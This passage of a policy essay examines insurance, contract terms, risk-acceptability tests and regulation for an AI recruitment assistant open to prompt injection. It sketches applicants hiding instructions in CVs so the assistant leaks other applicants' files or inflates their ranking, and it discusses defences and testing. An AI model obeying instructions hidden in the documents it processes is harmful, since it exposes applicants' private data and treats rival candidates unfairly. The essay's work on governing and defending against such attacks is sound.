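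Some insurers are withdrawing cover for AI. Since 1 January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to their general liability policies, using wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms for the industry. In late 2025, the insurer W. R. Berkley filed a much broader exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes. Leung and colleagues judged that it ruled out cover for 39 of the 55 threats. They also warn that a business may not realise its ordinary liability policy no longer covers AI.

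Insurance may not cover prompt attacks. Leung and colleagues expect most claims to go to cyber insurance, which typically covers unauthorised access to a computer system. The employer in the example invites strangers to send CVs, so an insurer could argue that an applicant who hid instructions in one was authorised to submit it. Before it needs to claim, the employer should get written confirmation of whether its policy covers such an attack.

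Insurance premiums may also not fall when a company takes the right precautions. Leung and colleagues found no insurance product that publicly priced the combination of private data, untrusted material and outside communication that Meta's Rule of Two is meant to prevent, so an employer that removes one of the three may still pay the same premium. They argue that companies should fix the design before thinking about insurance.

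Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because many of their customers rely on the same few models. In an invented example, an insurer covers 1,000 employers, each with a 10% chance of a $200,000 claim in any year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, totaling $20 million, and will almost never see more than 130. If the employers all use the same model, a new attack on it could instead cause them all to claim in one year out of ten, with no claims in the other nine. The average is still $20 million a year, but the insurer has to pay $200 million in the bad year.

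Leung and colleagues consider several ways to spread such losses, including pools in which companies insure one another, bonds that pass the risk to investors and, as a last resort, government support. These would make more cover available but would not make it reflect the danger, which it does not seem to do so far. A companion study compared the threats with 3,054 public AI incidents. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, although it had caused none of the incidents. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent problem.

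Even in a perfect insurance market, premiums would not reflect what many job applicants lose, because liability insurance covers only what the employer owes. If the law gives an applicant no claim for a lost interview, manipulated rankings cost the insurer nothing, and the premium gives the employer no reason to prevent them.

### Contracts

Companies can also divide losses between themselves by contract, and a sensible contract assigns each loss to the company best placed to prevent it. For example, the vendor would pay if its permission software let the assistant open the wrong file, and the employer would pay if it had switched that software off.

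Bargaining power often leads to a different division of liability. Leung and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud promise to protect business customers against certain legal claims, mainly that a model's output infringes someone's intellectual property. They describe these promises as narrow, because developers will not accept open-ended liability for everything their customers build. If an employer is sued over stolen CVs, the model's developer may not pay.

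Business software contracts also commonly cap the vendor's liability, often at about a year's fees. Suppose the employer pays $60,000 a year under a contract with such a cap, and a theft does $200,000 of harm (both figures are invented). Even if the vendor's mistake caused the theft, the employer could recover only $60,000 from the vendor. The vendor therefore has less reason to prevent thefts than the harm would justify.

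A contract between companies should settle how they divide a loss, but it should not determine whether the applicants are compensated, because they never signed it and could not negotiate it. The GDPR lets applicants claim against the employer whatever the vendor's terms say, and the new Product Liability Directive stops manufacturers from excluding their liability to victims for the kinds of damage it covers. When companies divide the loss, developers can fairly argue that they do not know what their customers will connect to a model, and that unlimited liability would force them to raise prices or refuse risky customers.

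### The people exposed

Fischhoff starts by observing that people choose between courses of action, each with its own risks and benefits, rather than accepting risks in isolation. A driver may take a risk to pass a slow car, but later wait until well after the bars close before driving home. Neither choice shows a level of risk that the driver would accept in every situation.

Fischhoff proposes that a technology's risk is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh its risks "for every member of society". Ordinary cost-benefit analysis adds up everyone's gains and losses, so a large gain for one group can hide a loss for another. Economists sometimes defend this by saying that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Fischhoff objects that the winners do not have to compensate anyone, and that the same people may lose every time.

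In the earlier invented example, an employer whose only control is human confirmation saves $300,000 a year and spends $90,000, so it gains $210,000. The remaining thefts do an expected $40,000 of harm a year. If all of that harm falls on applicants, society is still $170,000 better off, so the assistant passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But it fails Fischhoff's test unless the applicants also gain something worth more than the risk. Quicker replies might be enough for some of them, but an applicant who would have heard back just as soon from a human recruiter bears the risk without any benefit.

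Compensation could change the result. If the employer paid the victims $200,000 after each theft, it would expect to pay $40,000 a year and would still gain $170,000. But the isolating design would still cost more than it saved, so the employer would have no new financial reason to buy it, and the assistant would go on leaking data more often than the employer's ceiling allows. Some applicants might be content with the money, while others, such as someone hiding a job search from a current employer, would much rather the theft never happened. Even if a company has to pay for harm, someone must still decide how much harm it may cause.

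Taken literally, Fischhoff's rule would let one unhappy person veto a useful technology. Nobody could interview everyone affected, either, and most applicants have never heard of prompt injection. He accepts these limits and suggests interviewing samples of people in enough depth for them to understand the choice, then using the results as guidance on which trade-offs most people would accept. If a technology failed the test, its supporters would have to improve it or explain why it deserved an exception, but it would not be banned automatically. He also warns against letting experts guess what the public wants, because experts disagree about it.

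This is a good way to set an acceptable level of risk but a poor way to estimate the actual risk. Applicants can say whether they would accept a small chance of a leak to get an answer within two days, but not how small that chance is.

Letting applicants choose a human reader instead of the assistant would give those worried about data theft a real choice, provided that the employer also kept their files out of the assistant's reach. It would not help with manipulated rankings, because an applicant whose CV a human read fairly could still lose the last interview place to a rival who tricked the assistant.

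### How other industries divide the work

Older industries rarely give all three jobs to the same company.

| System | Who estimates the risk | Who sets the acceptable level | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners in the US | The manufacturer, under the regulator's supervision | The regulator | On international flights the airline pays injured passengers, up to a fixed amount without proof of fault |
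| Medical devices in the EU | The manufacturer, with outside review of riskier devices | Legislators require benefits to outweigh risks, and the manufacturer applies the test | The manufacturer, if the device is defective |
| Nuclear power in the UK | The operator, which must convince the regulator | The regulator | The operator, up to a cap, without proof of fault |
| Hiring assistant in the EU | The vendor | The vendor, subject to later review | Applicants, unless they can win compensation |

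In all of them, the company that builds or runs the system does most of the estimating, but somebody outside the company usually checks the estimate before the public is exposed to the risk. That check can fail. The US aviation regulator lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking on its behalf, and a congressional investigation criticised this arrangement after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

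Medical devices are the closest legal comparison, but a patient who accepts a risky implant normally expects to benefit from it, and a doctor can explain the alternatives. The hiring assistant mainly benefits the employer. British nuclear policy deals more directly with people who bear a risk for someone else's benefit, and the Sizewell B inquiry called for public opinion to count in judgments of risk.

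Aviation's limits themselves do not transfer to AI systems, because attackers adapt, unlike aircraft parts. Crashes are also impossible to overlook, so airlines and regulators steadily collect evidence that nobody has for manipulated rankings.

### Combining them for the recruitment assistant

Fraser and Bello y Villarino propose that a regulator with political legitimacy should guide judgements about acceptable risk, with real input from the people affected. In a more specific version, the regulator would set a minimum level of protection and companies could choose stricter criteria. HSE already does roughly this by combining a ceiling on risk with a requirement to reduce risk to a level that is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

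For stolen files, the minimum could start with a rule that a hiring assistant may open only the file of the applicant under review. That rule is specific enough to enforce, unlike the FTC's order in *LabMD*. The regulator could also limit each applicant's chance of having a file stolen to, say, 1 in 100,000 per year (an invented figure). The employer has 100,000 applicants, so it could lose an average of one file a year. If it also kept to its own ceiling of 0.1 thefts a year, each theft could expose an average of ten files.

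A limit for each applicant is not enough for a vendor with 200 such customers. They would have 20 million applicants between them, so the limit would allow an average of 200 stolen files a year. That average could come from 200 separate leaks each year or from a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing 200,000 files at once. A regulator of hiring software could set a separate and much stricter limit for attacks that work on many employers at once, as HSE does for accidents that kill 50 or more people.

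The vendor would still run most of the tests, but outside attackers should run some, and the regulator should see every result. The standards committee could specify the method, as Laux and colleagues suggest. Before choosing the limit, the regulator could ask a sample of recent applicants to compare a slow human process, an assistant with restricted access to files, and a more capable assistant without the restriction. Their answers would not bind the regulator, but it would have to explain any decision to allow more risk than most of the applicants would accept.

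Companies could object that a public minimum will go out of date, which is a good reason to review it every year and to have it limit harmful actions instead of requiring a particular filter. Vendors may also do no more than the minimum requires. Courts can discourage this by refusing to treat compliance as a complete defence, so that a vendor who ignored a cheap and obvious improvement could still be liable. This gives vendors less certainty than a safe harbour would, but it protects victims better when the regulator falls behind.

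This scheme, like every other, has more trouble with manipulated rankings. The regulator could require the vendor to publish how often hidden text moves a candidate up the list, and require the employer to compare that with how often exaggerated CVs fool its human recruiters. Nobody yet has the data to set a sensible limit on how often hidden text may succeed. Compensation would not help much, because a court could rarely tell who would otherwise have got the job.

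If the employer finds the attack early enough, a more practical remedy is to remove the hostile CV, or have a recruiter assess it by hand, and then run the ranking again. Anyone the attack had pushed below the cut-off would then get an interview. A regulator could require employers to keep the original CVs and rankings long enough to do this, and to check a random sample of shortlists before they fill the jobs.
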